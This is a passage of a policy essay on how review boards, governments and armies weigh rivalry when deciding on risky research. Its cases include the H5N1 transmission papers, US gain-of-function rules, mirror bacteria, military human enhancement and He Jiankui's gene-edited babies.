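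The board is not supposed to consider national rivalry, because any advantage over a rival would come from applying the knowledge later. The rule says only that long-range effects should not be counted as risks, but the University of Nevada, Reno's *370. Assessing Reasonableness of Risks in Relation to Benefits* tells its board not to count them as benefits either. An applicant could still argue that the knowledge is more important because a rival is seeking it, but a board of doctors and local residents would have no way to check that claim.

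Boards have some room to consider harm to people who are not research subjects. According to *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, a paper from the Department of Health and Human Services, the regulations contain little about such harm, but boards commonly consider it anyway. For example, a board might ask whether a volunteer could infect his family.

Much of the most dangerous biological research never reaches an institutional review board because it involves no human subjects. If scientists infect ferrets with a virus, one committee reviews the animals' welfare and another checks that the laboratory can contain the virus. Neither committee's main job is to ask whether the world would be better off without the results.

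### The bird flu papers

In 2011, the US government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) whether *Science* and *Nature* should publish two papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had created versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists often use to study human flu. Both teams had funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and both had finished their experiments and submitted their papers before the government consulted the board. *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens with Enhanced Pandemic Potential* explains that the board could only give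 advice because it had no legal power over publication.

In December 2011 the board recommended publishing the conclusions without the details needed to repeat the experiments. NIH's *Press Statement on the NSABB Review of H5N1 Research* (2011) explained that the details could help "those who would seek to do harm". The vote was unanimous, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The board also worried, though less, that well-meaning scientists might repeat the work and have an accident.

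The following month, Fouchier, Kawaoka and other leading flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that could make H5N1 spread more easily between mammals. They also agreed not to experiment with live H5N1 viruses that already spread more easily, according to *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, a report from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious disease news service. The signatories included Hualan Chen, who ran a leading flu laboratory in Harbin, China. Competitors had therefore agreed to pause together, including at least one in a country that Americans often cite as the reason they cannot stop.

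The researchers extended the pause, and it lasted about a year. It was easier to keep than a pause in AI development would be because few laboratories could do the work, their leaders knew each other, and a scientist who cheated would have had trouble publishing the results. The signatories had also promised only to wait while they explained the benefits and governments reviewed the safety rules.

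Eight months into the pause, *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research* argued that scientists should resume the work if their own governments and institutions had approved it. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues, in *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, ended the pause in January 2013 because its aims had been "met in some countries" and nearly met in others. US-funded laboratories still had to wait for new US rules, which came out on 21 February, according to Yandell in *Regulating Dangerous Research*.

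Meanwhile, the board had changed its advice after meeting again in March 2012 to consider revised papers, new data and a classified security briefing. It unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's paper in full, and voted 12 to 6 to publish the data and methods in Fouchier's after some corrections. In the NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the majority said that the revised papers did not appear to enable misuse in the near term, because the altered viruses did not seem to be both highly lethal and able to spread through the air. The majority also expected the findings to help health officials watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, and feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation. The minority thought that Fouchier's paper could directly enable misuse and that its benefits would be slow to arrive.

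Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained that NIH had slanted the meeting's agenda towards publication. CIDRAP, the research centre Osterholm directed, reported NIH's denial in *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB*. The government accepted the new advice in April, and both papers appeared within a few months.

### What it meant that others could repeat the work

People drew opposite conclusions from the possibility that others could repeat the experiments. In December the board treated it as a reason to withhold the details. Some virologists replied that withholding them was pointless, because a competent laboratory could work them out. In March the board noted that both teams had used well-known techniques and that other laboratories would probably consider similar experiments. It concluded that governments needed rules for assessing such experiments before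 anyone carried them out, but it did not give the likelihood of similar work elsewhere as a reason to publish.

If others can easily repeat an experiment once they know that it works, censoring the paper achieves little, so reviewers need to decide before the experiment whether it should be done. The American hydrogen bomb test of 1952 similarly showed the Soviets that a better design existed. Withholding details might still have gained some time for people working on vaccines, but the board found no practical way to share the full papers only with them.

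Defenders of the research were more concerned about how the virus might evolve in nature than about a competing country. They wanted to be able to recognise the warning signs if H5N1 was going to evolve the ability to spread between people. Nobody can dispute this version of premise 1 by appealing to diplomacy, since wild viruses will keep evolving whatever laboratories do. The argument still depends on premise 3, that the research improves the outcome by more than the risk it adds. The minority pointed out that wild viruses might evolve differently from the laboratory ones, in which case the findings could distract health officials from the changes that mattered.

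### From the 2014 pause to the 2024 policy

These experiments are gain-of-function research, which gives an organism a new or stronger trait. Most of it is harmless. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government paused funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses spread more easily or cause worse disease. *Recommended Policy Guidance* (2017), from OSTP, the White House science office, set out the kind of review agencies needed before they could lift the pause.

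In 2017, the US Department of Health and Human Services adopted the *Framework for Guiding Funding Decisions about Proposed Research Involving Enhanced Potential Pandemic Pathogens*. The framework required special review of any project reasonably expected to create, transfer or use a pathogen that could cause a pandemic and that scientists had made more transmissible or more harmful. Experts in fields such as biosafety, law, ethics and biodefence judged each project by eight criteria. The science had to be sound, the pathogen had to be a credible source of a future pandemic, the benefits to society had to justify the risks, and no safer method could answer the same question equally well. The other criteria concerned the laboratory's competence, responsible communication, continuing oversight and ethics. The experts could recommend approval, rejection, changes to the experiments or extra safety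 measures, and the funding agency made the final decision.

None of the eight criteria mentions what other laboratories or countries are doing. The experts could also consider "additional relevant factors", so an applicant could argue that a competitor would do the work anyway. If so, approval would add less benefit as well as less danger, which makes the argument weaker than it sounds. In the invented example below, there is an 80% chance that another laboratory will do the same work and publish it, whatever ours does.

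| | Nobody else would do it | 80% chance that another laboratory does it |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of our findings | 10 | 2 |
| Danger that someone misuses them | −4 | −0.8 |
| Danger of an accident in our laboratory | −3 | −3 |
| Total | 3 | −1.8 |

A competitor that plans to publish the same research makes a laboratory's own project harder to justify. The competitor's publication would bring most of the benefit and most of the danger of misuse whether or not the laboratory proceeds, but proceeding would add a separate risk of an accident. The project may be easier to justify if the competitor is a secret weapons programme like the Soviet one, because it would not share its findings and others might need their own to prepare a defence.

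According to HHS, only three projects went through review under the framework. Two were proposals to continue H5N1 work in the same laboratories in Wisconsin and the Netherlands, and the experts approved both with changes. The public learned of these approvals only when *Science* reported them, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *After criticism, federal officials to revisit policy for reviewing risky virus experiments*. HHS and NIH then publicised the approvals but did not release the risk reviews, so outsiders could not see how the experts had weighed the dangers or whether anyone had mentioned competitors. The experts also approved part of the third project, but NIH's infectious disease institute decided to fund safer alternatives instead.

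Reviewers also have to weigh risks that most experts acknowledge against benefits that they dispute. For *High Risk Research* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, interviewed eight specialists. Seven said that the riskiest gain-of-function research can cause accidents or help someone make a weapon. They split four to four on whether it had helped produce vaccines or treatments. None of the literature GAO reviewed identified an outbreak that had definitely come from such research, although one source described COVID-19 as a possible case, and one specialist was convinced that it was.

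In May 2024 the White House announced a policy that combined the review of pandemic pathogens with the review of other dual-use research. It covered more experiments than the previous rules but fewer than an earlier draft, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. NIH suspended funding for research covered by the order in June, but the September deadline passed without a new policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts for NIH, told Reason (2025) that there was no practical reason for the delay.

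### What applies in the United States now

The replacement policy, *Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (United States Government, 2026), is dated 20 July and came more than ten months late. It bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. The ban covers research on any biological agent if the work could seriously harm society and either aims at one of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist vaccines or drugs, and recreating an extinct pathogen.

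Research that only "could potentially" produce one of these outcomes can still receive money after a review. The scientist leading the project has to state in writing whether it falls into either category. If it might, a committee of at least five experts at the scientist's institution helps assess the risks and benefits and plan safeguards. A single national body then has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funding agency. The policy calls this body independent, but the funding agencies set it up and its members include government officials. The body can audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say their work is not dangerous. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose their current funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

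Most of this procedure has not yet replaced the suspension. NIH's *Release of U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that all potentially dangerous projects remain paused until NIH sets its own requirements. Agencies had until 17 November to issue guidance, but NIH does not appear to have done so. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, reports that forty projects NIH paused in 2025 are still on hold and that about half of them concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

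The policy rejects the argument from competition more firmly than any of the AI companies' rules. According to its opening section, some research should not happen "domestically or abroad in any circumstance". The ban has no exception for work that a rival is already doing, so it amounts to unilateral restraint, at least in government-funded research. The Speaker of the House, from the same party as the president, had rejected a moratorium on AI because the United States would lose its edge to China. Officials probably find it easier to hold back here because a more contagious flu virus would threaten Americans too, and a country would gain no obvious lasting advantage by making one first.

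Rivalry can still affect research that needs review but is not banned. The head of an agency can ask for a decision within 30 days if the benefits exceed the risks and the work is "critical to national security" or a necessary response to a declared emergency. A foreign weapons programme would be an obvious reason for such a request, and intelligence agencies can give the reviewers information about one. The request does not guarantee approval, but it reduces the time for scrutiny when the pressure to approve is greatest. By contrast, Anthropic's policy requires extra approval when a comparison with competitors plays a major role.

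Scientists' main complaint is that the policy is vague. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thinks it could turn out anywhere "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. The American Society for Microbiology (2026) objects that the line between dangerous and potentially dangerous research is ambiguous although the penalties are high. A researcher who is unsure whether a risk is "substantial" may avoid a useful experiment because a mistake could cost five years of funding.

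### Germany's advisory committees

Germany relies much more on advice. In 2014 the German Ethics Council, which advises the government and parliament, proposed a law requiring scientists to consult a national commission before starting dangerous dual-use research. Parliament did not adopt it. Instead, the country's main research funder and its national academy of sciences asked universities and institutes to set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research, known by the German abbreviation KEF.

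A German committee for ethics in security-relevant research (KEF) can consider work in any discipline if other people could directly misuse the results to cause serious harm. It can suggest changes or advise a scientist to abandon a project, but its opinion is generally not binding, and the German constitution protects freedom of research. An American funding agency has more power, but mainly over projects that need its money, while a KEF can examine a project at its university regardless of who funds it.

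| | US framework of 2017 | US policy of 2026 | German KEFs |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers review | Making a potential pandemic pathogen more dangerous | Possible dangerous changes to any biological agent | Serious potential for direct misuse, in any field |
| Who decides | The funding agency, after expert review | The funding agency, after national review, unless the work is banned | Usually the scientist, after hearing the committee |
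| Strongest measure | Refusing money | Withdrawing money and refusing more for up to five years | Advising against the project |
| How a rival's work could count | As an "additional relevant factor" | As a national security reason for faster review | As part of the committee's general discussion |

A German scientist can tell a KEF that a foreign laboratory will do the work anyway, and the committee can take this into account. But a university committee will rarely know more about a secret foreign programme than the applicant does, which is a good reason to give such claims little weight unless a government can confirm them.

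### Mirror-image bacteria

All these bodies work best if scientists recognise a danger early, as some did with mirror-image bacteria. Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands, but life mainly uses one form of each. A mirror bacterium, which nobody has made, would be built from the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that such a bacterium might escape the immune defences of people, animals and plants, and that the viruses that infect ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. With enough food, it might spread almost unchecked.

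"Confronting Risks of Mirror Life" estimated that making mirror bacteria was at least ten years away. Some of the scientists who wrote it had once hoped to help make them. The paper recommended that nobody try unless new evidence showed that the bacteria would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for attempts. It did not object to making individual mirror molecules, which could be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

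The scientists raised their concerns before anyone was competing to build a mirror organism. No laboratory had a lead to protect, no company depended on the technology, and most of the expected medical benefits seemed possible without a living mirror organism. Such an organism would also endanger whoever created it. In the simple games described earlier, if the shared disaster is large enough, holding back is the best choice whatever a rival does. If the scientists are right about the danger, even a country that expects its rival to build a mirror bacterium has no reason to build one too, though it might want to study defences.

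Waiting until someone had nearly made mirror bacteria would have made restraint harder. But it is also easy to give up something ten years away. As the necessary techniques become cheaper, more people will be able to try, and restraint will fail if even one of them thinks the warning is exaggerated and goes ahead. The danger to the makers may not deter everyone either, since the Soviet Union made weapons from smallpox, which could have spread back to its own people. The warning may have given someone the idea, but without it biologists might have kept working towards mirror bacteria without realising the danger.

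The US policy of July 2026 adopts part of the scientists' recommendation by including mirror organisms in its funding ban. According to 虎嗅网, no government had passed a law against the research by September, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was appropriate yet.

### Whether strict rules move work abroad

A common objection to strict rules is that the work moves to a country with weaker ones. The home country then loses the knowledge, and the world may end up with more dangerous laboratories. This is premise 1 applied to regulation, and other fields offer some evidence for it. After President Bush restricted federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells in 2001, the biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge. The economists Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern later found that American research in the field fell 35–40% below the expected level. It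 recovered within a few years, partly through collaboration with scientists abroad.

Many countries wanted stem cell research because it promised treatments and profits, but few laboratories want to make flu viruses more dangerous, and those that do often depend on public money. According to HHS, when the American pause began in 2014, the laboratories running the two H5N1 projects that later went through review used their grants for other research rather than taking them elsewhere. The new H5N1 funding was not released until 2019. One of the laboratories was in the Netherlands, so American funding rules restrained research in a country where American law does not apply. The laboratories may have done similar work with other money, which the HHS account would not show.

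The main NIH grant that supported bat coronavirus studies in Wuhan began in June 2014, four months before the pause. The pause therefore cannot explain why the work went there, although people sometimes cite the studies as evidence that it pushed dangerous research abroad. The studies are better evidence that a funder can pay for risky work in places it supervises poorly.

A ban can make the world safer even if some work moves abroad. Suppose laboratories there are three times as likely to have a serious accident. A ban then increases the total danger only if more than a third of the work moves. The danger would rise by 50% if half of the work moved, and fall by 70% if a tenth did. A ban is more likely to reduce the danger if the country persuades others to adopt similar rules, as the American guidance of 2017 recommended.

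To keep American money from following research abroad, the 2026 policy bans federal funding for life science research in "countries of concern" and requires laboratories elsewhere to meet American safety standards. Allen Segal of the American Society for Microbiology, who opposes much of the policy, told CIDRAP that it was a step towards making the rest of the world meet those standards. That is plausible for countries that want American grants. But when the United States stops funding research in a country, it can no longer attach conditions and loses a source of information about what the laboratories there are doing.

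Dangerous research could also move from universities to private companies without leaving the United States. An institution that receives federal life science money has to report its dangerous privately funded research, but federal policy can only encourage a company with no such money to follow similar rules. The government says it needs new legislation to stop all of this research. GAO has repeatedly recommended that a single agency assess the combined risks from all high-security laboratories, including private ones, but as of December 2025 nobody had acted on this.

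## Human enhancement under military and commercial rivalry

Human enhancement is the use of drugs, devices or genetic changes to raise human abilities beyond what health requires. It mostly endangers the person who is enhanced, whereas a more contagious virus endangers everyone, including the country that makes it. That makes it easier for a government or company to accept the risk on somebody else's behalf. Rivalry also affects an enhancement's value, because some of its benefits disappear once everyone has it.

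### Gains that cancel out

An absolute gain is worth having however many other people have it. Immunity to malaria is as good for me if my neighbour has it too, and probably better. A positional gain comes from being ahead of others, so it shrinks as they catch up. In the 1970s, the economist Fred Hirsch compared positional gains to standing on tiptoe in a crowd.

Suppose 1,000 athletes all take a drug that raises performance by 10% and carries a 2% risk of serious harm. An athlete who would have scored 100 now scores 110, and one who would have scored 90 scores 99. The same people win the medals, but about 20 athletes are seriously harmed.

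Each athlete may still have a strong reason to take the drug. In the invented example below, two equal rivals compete for a prize worth 100. If only one takes the drug, that one wins. Anyone who takes it faces a 2% risk of a harm valued at 500, which lowers their expected payoff by 10. The last column adds a health benefit worth 15 for each person who takes it.

| Our payoff if | Positional gain only | With a health benefit of 15 |
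|---|---|---|
| neither takes it | 50 | 50 |
| only we take it | 90 | 105 |
| only the rival takes it | 0 | 0 |
| both take it | 40 | 55 |

In both columns, each rival does better by taking the drug, whatever the other does. The first column is a prisoner's dilemma, so a ban they could enforce would help them both, but in the second it would leave them both worse off. We therefore can't tell whether competitors should be allowed to take a drug just from knowing that they all would.

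Many enhancements give people an advantage over rivals and also bring benefits that remain when everyone has them. A pill that keeps surgeons alert may advance their careers, but it also helps their patients. In war, faster reactions are valuable mainly if the enemy's are slower, while a treatment that stops bleeding saves lives even if both armies have it.

From the 1970s, East German sports officials sought a positional gain by giving steroids to thousands of athletes, including teenage girls, and often told them that the pills were vitamins. East Germany won 40 gold medals at the 1976 Olympics, but many of the athletes suffered lasting damage to their health. Sport now has a form of mutual restraint, in which athletes accept a common ban and give samples to inspectors. This system catches only some cheats, but armies have nothing comparable.

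### What armies say about their rivals

Without a common ban, each army has to decide for itself how far to enhance its soldiers. The French Defence Ethics Committee's *Opinion on the Augmented Soldier* (2020) covers anything that crosses the "body barrier" to raise a soldier's abilities, such as a drug or an implant. It also covers vaccines and malaria pills, which most people would call ordinary health care, but not an exoskeleton that a soldier can take off.

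The committee said research "must not be inhibited", in case French forces fell behind their rivals. But it did not treat competition as justifying every use of the results. It ruled out genetic modification "whatever the circumstances", along with cognitive augmentation that would affect a soldier's free will in deciding to fire, anything that would prevent a return to civilian life, and anything whose side effects nobody has studied. It also rejected the argument that soldiers can hardly object to an untested drug because they accept death for their country.

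Some of its less dramatic rules are also relevant to rivalry. Commanders should compare each augmentation with the alternatives, such as night-vision binoculars instead of eye surgery, which tests premise 4. Outside exceptional circumstances, they should not use augmentation to justify demanding longer duty or less rest. Without that rule, a pill that let soldiers stay awake for 40 hours might soon lead to plans for 40-hour missions, and the soldiers would suffer the side effects without any benefit.

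Florence Parly, then France's defence minister, said that the country was not developing invasive augmentations, but that the committee's opinion "isn't set in stone", according to IFLScience. A future government could therefore cite a rival's programme to justify changing the limits.

*Human Augmentation – The Dawn of a New Paradigm* (2021), a study by British and German military planners, sets no limits on what a rival's conduct could justify, though as a study it does not authorise or forbid anything. It calls humans the "weakest link" in modern warfare, according to *MoD report urges embrace of human augmentation* (2021), a critical summary by the campaign group Drone Wars. The planners thought that national interest, more than any ethical argument, might ultimately decide whether countries used augmentation, and that countries that refused it could lose security and influence to those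 that adopted it.

UK Strategic Command (2021) warned on its blog that being left behind in augmentation could be "even more dangerous" than being left behind in cyber warfare. That seems doubtful, because a hostile program can disable thousands of computers in minutes and enhancing an army would take longer.

In its main report, published in April 2025, the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises the US Congress, warned that adversaries "could engineer 'super soldiers'" with greater intelligence and endurance (NSCEB, 2025). It expected biotechnology to change warfare whether or not the United States took the lead, and saw "no sensible choice" except to maintain overwhelming superiority. Yet the commission would keep the American ban on biological weapons even though it believes other countries have programmes to make them, so it accepts that a rival's conduct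 is not enough to determine what the United States may do.

The commission did not draw a similar line for enhancement. NSCEB's *Define Department of Defense Principles for Ethical Use of Biotechnology* asked Congress to make the Pentagon define ethical principles, and suggested that they cover informed consent, reversibility and heritable treatments. NSCEB reported that a Senate committee added a requirement for ethical guidelines to its version of the annual defence bill. Giordano's *Biotechnology in the FY 2026 NDAA* (2025) lists ethics among the subjects of the bill's 17 biotechnology provisions. The act, which President Trump signed on 18 December 2025, also created a Biotechnology Management Office and called for a defence biotechnology strategy, according to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Final FY 2026 NDAA Includes BIOSECURE Act Provisions* (2025).

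In June 2026 the same Senate committee requested a briefing comparing American biotechnology with that of near-peer competitors, according to NSCEB's *Senate Committee Again Advances Biotech Priorities for Defense* (2026). The request is sensible, but the briefing would have been more useful before Congress acted on the belief that there was a race.

NATO's own strategy also cites systematic investment by rivals. NATO members commit to using enhancement only with a person's "explicit and informed consent" and after stringent safety procedures. They treat reversibility and heritability as important, but not as clear dividing lines between acceptable and unacceptable use. NATO is therefore stricter than the French committee about consent and more permissive about genetic changes.

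| | What it allows | What it rules out | What rivalry changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| French committee | Drugs and implants, with medical supervision, and very open research | Genetic changes, interference with free will in firing, unstudied methods | The case for research, but not the red lines |
| UK–German paper | Nothing formally, though it encourages investment | Nothing formally | Possibly everything |
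| US commission | Building superior military biotechnology | Biological weapons, with limits on enhancement left to the Pentagon | The urgency, but not the weapons ban |
| NATO strategy | Lawful, tested and voluntary enhancement | Enhancement without explicit consent | The case for investment, but not the principles |

### The evidence for Chinese super soldiers

The NSCEB's warning is mostly about what China could do. As evidence of what China is doing, the commission says the Communist Party has long called for "population improvement" and has backed research into the genetic basis of intelligence. It also mentions the Chinese scientist who created the first gene-edited babies in 2018. Breaking Defense (2025) placed the super soldiers "at the very edge of plausibility".

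In December 2020 John Ratcliffe, then the director of national intelligence, wrote in the Wall Street Journal that China had tested members of its army in the hope of developing soldiers with biologically enhanced capabilities, but he published no evidence. In 2019 the analysts Elsa Kania and Wilson VornDick had examined Chinese military writings and found real interest in gene editing, but Kania described its use to enhance soldiers as hypothetical. More recently, Biggs's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* proposed that Congress declare Chinese strategy to be "potentially enabling the development of enhanced soldier capabilities", where "potentially" fairly reflects the evidence.

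The most concrete example is a Chinese experiment reported by the South China Morning Post in 2023. Military scientists inserted a gene from the tardigrade, a microscopic animal that survives extreme radiation, into human embryonic stem cells, and the altered cells survived X-rays much better than ordinary ones. The experiment shows that military scientists are interested in making human cells tougher, but it is far from producing a radiation-resistant soldier.

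Biology also makes a genetically enhanced army unlikely soon. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants, most of which have tiny effects. Ehud Karavani, Shai Carmi and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the most promising of ten embryos would raise IQ by about 2.5 points on average. Editing could in principle achieve more, but nobody has shown how to change hundreds of variants safely in one embryo. A child edited as an embryo next year could not enlist until the mid-2040s.

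The Soviet germ weapons programme stayed largely hidden for almost two decades, so a lack of public evidence doesn't rule out a secret Chinese enhancement programme. But premise 2 also requires that such a programme would give China an important advantage, and a stronger or cleverer infantryman is still vulnerable to a drone. Drugs for alertness and devices that connect soldiers to machines are much nearer to use, and Western armies are interested in those too.

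### Consent under command

Civilians can usually refuse an enhancement they doubt is safe, but soldiers have to obey lawful orders. Even when an officer only suggests an enhancement, a soldier who refuses may lose a promotion or a place in the unit. The French committee calls this kind of pressure "implicit coercion". It can also come from other soldiers, if they see someone who refuses as a danger to the group.

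The committee treats consent as the rule but lets commanders override it in exceptional cases, as they already do with vaccines and malaria pills. Even then, soldiers must be told the risks. French forces use stimulants only with each soldier's agreement. To show that this is practical, the committee notes that 37% of the air force pilots in the 2011 Libya campaign did not take slow-release caffeine, despite flying at night. It is hard to claim that a mission requires a stimulant if more than a third of its pilots can do without one.

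The United States protects consent more firmly in research than in ordinary service. *The Human Volunteer in Military Biomedical Research*, by Amoroso and Wenger, describes past American military experiments with mustard gas, radiation and LSD. A federal statute, 10 U.S.C. 980, now bars the Defense Department from funding research with human subjects unless they have given informed consent in advance. If the research is intended to benefit the subject, a legal representative may consent instead. The secretary of defense can waive the rule for a specific project to develop a medical product that the armed forces need, but only if the project may directly benefit the subject and complies with all other laws.

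The statute makes no exception for when a rival is ahead. Its waiver would rarely apply to enhancement, because a healthy soldier who tests an experimental stimulant is unlikely to benefit medically. Pentagon rules give soldiers some further protection against pressure by keeping their superiors out of study recruitment.

But 10 U.S.C. 980 covers only research. Once regulators have approved a product, commanders can order soldiers to take it, as they do with many vaccines. An enemy threat has also weakened consent for products not approved for the purpose. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) allowed the Pentagon to give troops pyridostigmine bromide, a drug meant to help them survive nerve gas, without their consent. Congress later decided that only the president could waive consent in such cases. Iraq did have chemical weapons, so this was a stronger case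 than a rumour about super soldiers, and the drug was meant to protect the people who took it.

Military personnel can be pressured into using enhancements that are officially voluntary. US Air Force pilots who took amphetamines on long missions signed a form saying they had a choice, but a commander could ground a pilot who declined. In April 2002, two American pilots mistakenly bombed Canadian troops in Afghanistan, killing four. The pilots' lawyers argued that the Air Force had pressured their clients into taking the pills and that the drug had impaired the pilots' judgment.

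The Pentagon's testosterone programme raises the same problem. In July 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered testosterone screening for everyone in the armed forces aged 30 or over and made it optional for younger members. Clinical guidance followed in September, according to *Statement by Chief Pentagon Spokesman, Sean Parnell, on the Clinical Guidance*. *Testosterone-Fueled Troops?* (Orellana Hernandez, 2026) reported that treatment is voluntary, even for those aged 30 or over, whose screening is compulsory.

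Hegseth said the programme was "not about artificial enhancement". That is correct if doctors treat only real hormone deficiencies. But *The Pentagon Wants to 'Optimize' Service Members* (Merryman, 2026) cites a review of the records of 2.8 million men on active duty, only 0.43% of whom had a diagnosed deficiency. Screening will probably find more cases, but it will also flag healthy men. If 430 men in every 100,000 have a deficiency, a test that finds all of them but wrongly flags 5% of the others will flag about 5,400 men, more than nine in ten of them healthy. Careful doctors would repeat the test and look for symptoms. But Parnell described the aim as treating "suboptimal" hormone levels and strengthening performance, which could easily extend to men who are not ill.

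Doctors have also questioned the evidence for the plan (Lapid, 2026, *Doctors question evidence behind Pentagon’s testosterone screening plan*). In a September speech to military leaders, Hegseth praised "patriotic cowboys" and testosterone testing together. An ambitious officer might reasonably wonder whether refusing testing would hurt their career.

### Brain–computer interfaces

A brain–computer interface reads signals from the brain, and sometimes sends signals back, so that a person can control a machine. Most people who have received implants in trials are paralysed, and they benefit whether or not anyone else has an implant. The National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB) is more worried about a rival's healthy soldiers, who it imagines would form a "seamless human-machine team" with AI and make decisions faster than Americans could.

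China's science ministry published ethics guidelines for this research in February 2024. Under the guidelines, researchers should focus on restoring lost abilities. They may also explore enhancement to some extent, including devices that regulate attention, sleep or memory in healthy people, but only under strict regulation and where there is a clear benefit. Projects need ethics review and informed consent, and researchers should protect people's autonomy and not weaken their ability to make decisions.

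The guidelines suggest that China recognises some ethical limits on enhancement, but they don't forbid it, and phrases such as "clear benefit" are vague enough that a ministry could count winning a war as one. It is also unclear how far the guidelines restrain military laboratories, or what happens to researchers who ignore them. In 2025 seven Chinese government bodies issued a plan to build a globally competitive industry in these devices by 2030, which puts researchers under pressure to work quickly even though they are supposed to be cautious.

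American policy combines the same motives. In 2018 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, launched a programme to develop interfaces that able-bodied soldiers could use without surgery for tasks such as controlling drones. Elon Musk's company Neuralink tests its implants on patients, but Musk has long said the eventual aim is to let people keep up with AI. American regulators assess an implant as a medical device, for safety and effectiveness in a particular use. That process can protect patients, but it was not designed to prevent competition that makes healthy people feel they need an implant to keep their jobs.

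A military implant might be a disadvantage. The French committee noted that an enemy could attack the software in a brain implant or a prosthesis, as researchers have already shown with pacemakers and insulin pumps. A soldier can't throw away a compromised implant the way he could a radio. An army that expects its rival to adopt implants therefore has a reason to study how to disrupt them, which it can do without operating on its own healthy soldiers.

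### How He Jiankui got past ethics review

In November 2018 the Chinese biophysicist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited when they were embryos. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The girls may pass the changes on to their children.

Chinese rules already prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and a proper review should have stopped the experiment. He Jiankui produced an approval from the ethics committee of a private hospital in Shenzhen, but the hospital said the signatures were probably forged. Provincial investigators concluded in January 2019 that he had forged the ethics documents. The fathers were HIV-positive, which should have disqualified them from fertility treatment under Chinese rules, so other people took their blood tests. The consent form described the project as research on an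 AIDS vaccine. He Jiankui entered the trial in a public register only weeks before the announcement, long after the embryos had been implanted.

Several foreign scientists had known of the plans, and some had objected privately, but none made the experiment public. A review body can't judge an experiment it doesn't know about, and if it relies on the applicant's documents, it needs some way to check them.

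The children would have gained little even if the editing had worked as intended. Clinics can already wash sperm to prevent a father from passing on HIV, and people can avoid infection later in life by other means. The edits also did not match the natural mutation known to protect against the virus, so nobody could be sure what they would do. Resistance to HIV would have been an absolute gain for the girls, but much of the scientist's gain was positional, because only one person can be the first to create gene-edited babies. Rivalry of this kind can become a reason to put someone else at risk. In the ethics application, his team hoped to stand out in an increasingly competitive international field, as MIT Technology Review reported in 2018.

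A Chinese court sentenced He Jiankui to three years in prison in December 2019. China then made it a crime to implant an edited embryo, punishable by up to seven years in prison, and its science ministry repeated the ban in guidelines issued in 2024. NSCEB uses He's embryo-editing experiment to suggest that Chinese scientists are turning to gene editing for "population improvement". The experiment is better evidence of one scientist's ambition and of weak supervision than of a national programme.

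### Firms that look for a permissive country

In May 2025, three organisations representing gene-therapy scientists and companies called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable genome editing. They argued that the technique was not safe and that few families needed it. Most couples at risk of passing on a genetic disease can have their embryos tested and use an unaffected one. The organisations also had a commercial reason for restraint, since their members develop treatments for people already alive, and a scandal over damaged babies could hurt the field.

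Several start-ups nevertheless hope to proceed with embryo editing. Preventive, in San Francisco, has raised about $30 million from investors including Sam Altman of OpenAI. Manhattan Genomics, in New York, originally called itself the Manhattan Project. Both say they want to prevent disease, and Preventive says it will not start a pregnancy unless its research shows that editing is safe. Founders of a third company, Bootstrap Bio, are also interested in enhancing traits. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Preventive had been looking for places that would allow embryo editing, including the United Arab Emirates.

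The countries with the most advanced fertility medicine generally forbid starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo. In 2020 Françoise Baylis and colleagues found 75 countries that prohibited it, a few with exceptions, and none that expressly permitted it.

| Country | Rule on starting a pregnancy with an edited embryo |
|---|---|
| United States | Since December 2015, Congress has used annual spending laws to stop the FDA from considering applications |
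| United Kingdom | A crime, though clinics may replace faulty mitochondria under licence |
| China | A crime in serious cases since 2021, with up to seven years in prison |
| Germany | A crime, with up to five years in prison |
| France | Forbidden by the Civil Code |

The American rule is the weakest in the table. It stops the regulator from approving a trial, but Congress has to keep renewing it, and it does not prevent an American company from developing the method at home and using it abroad.

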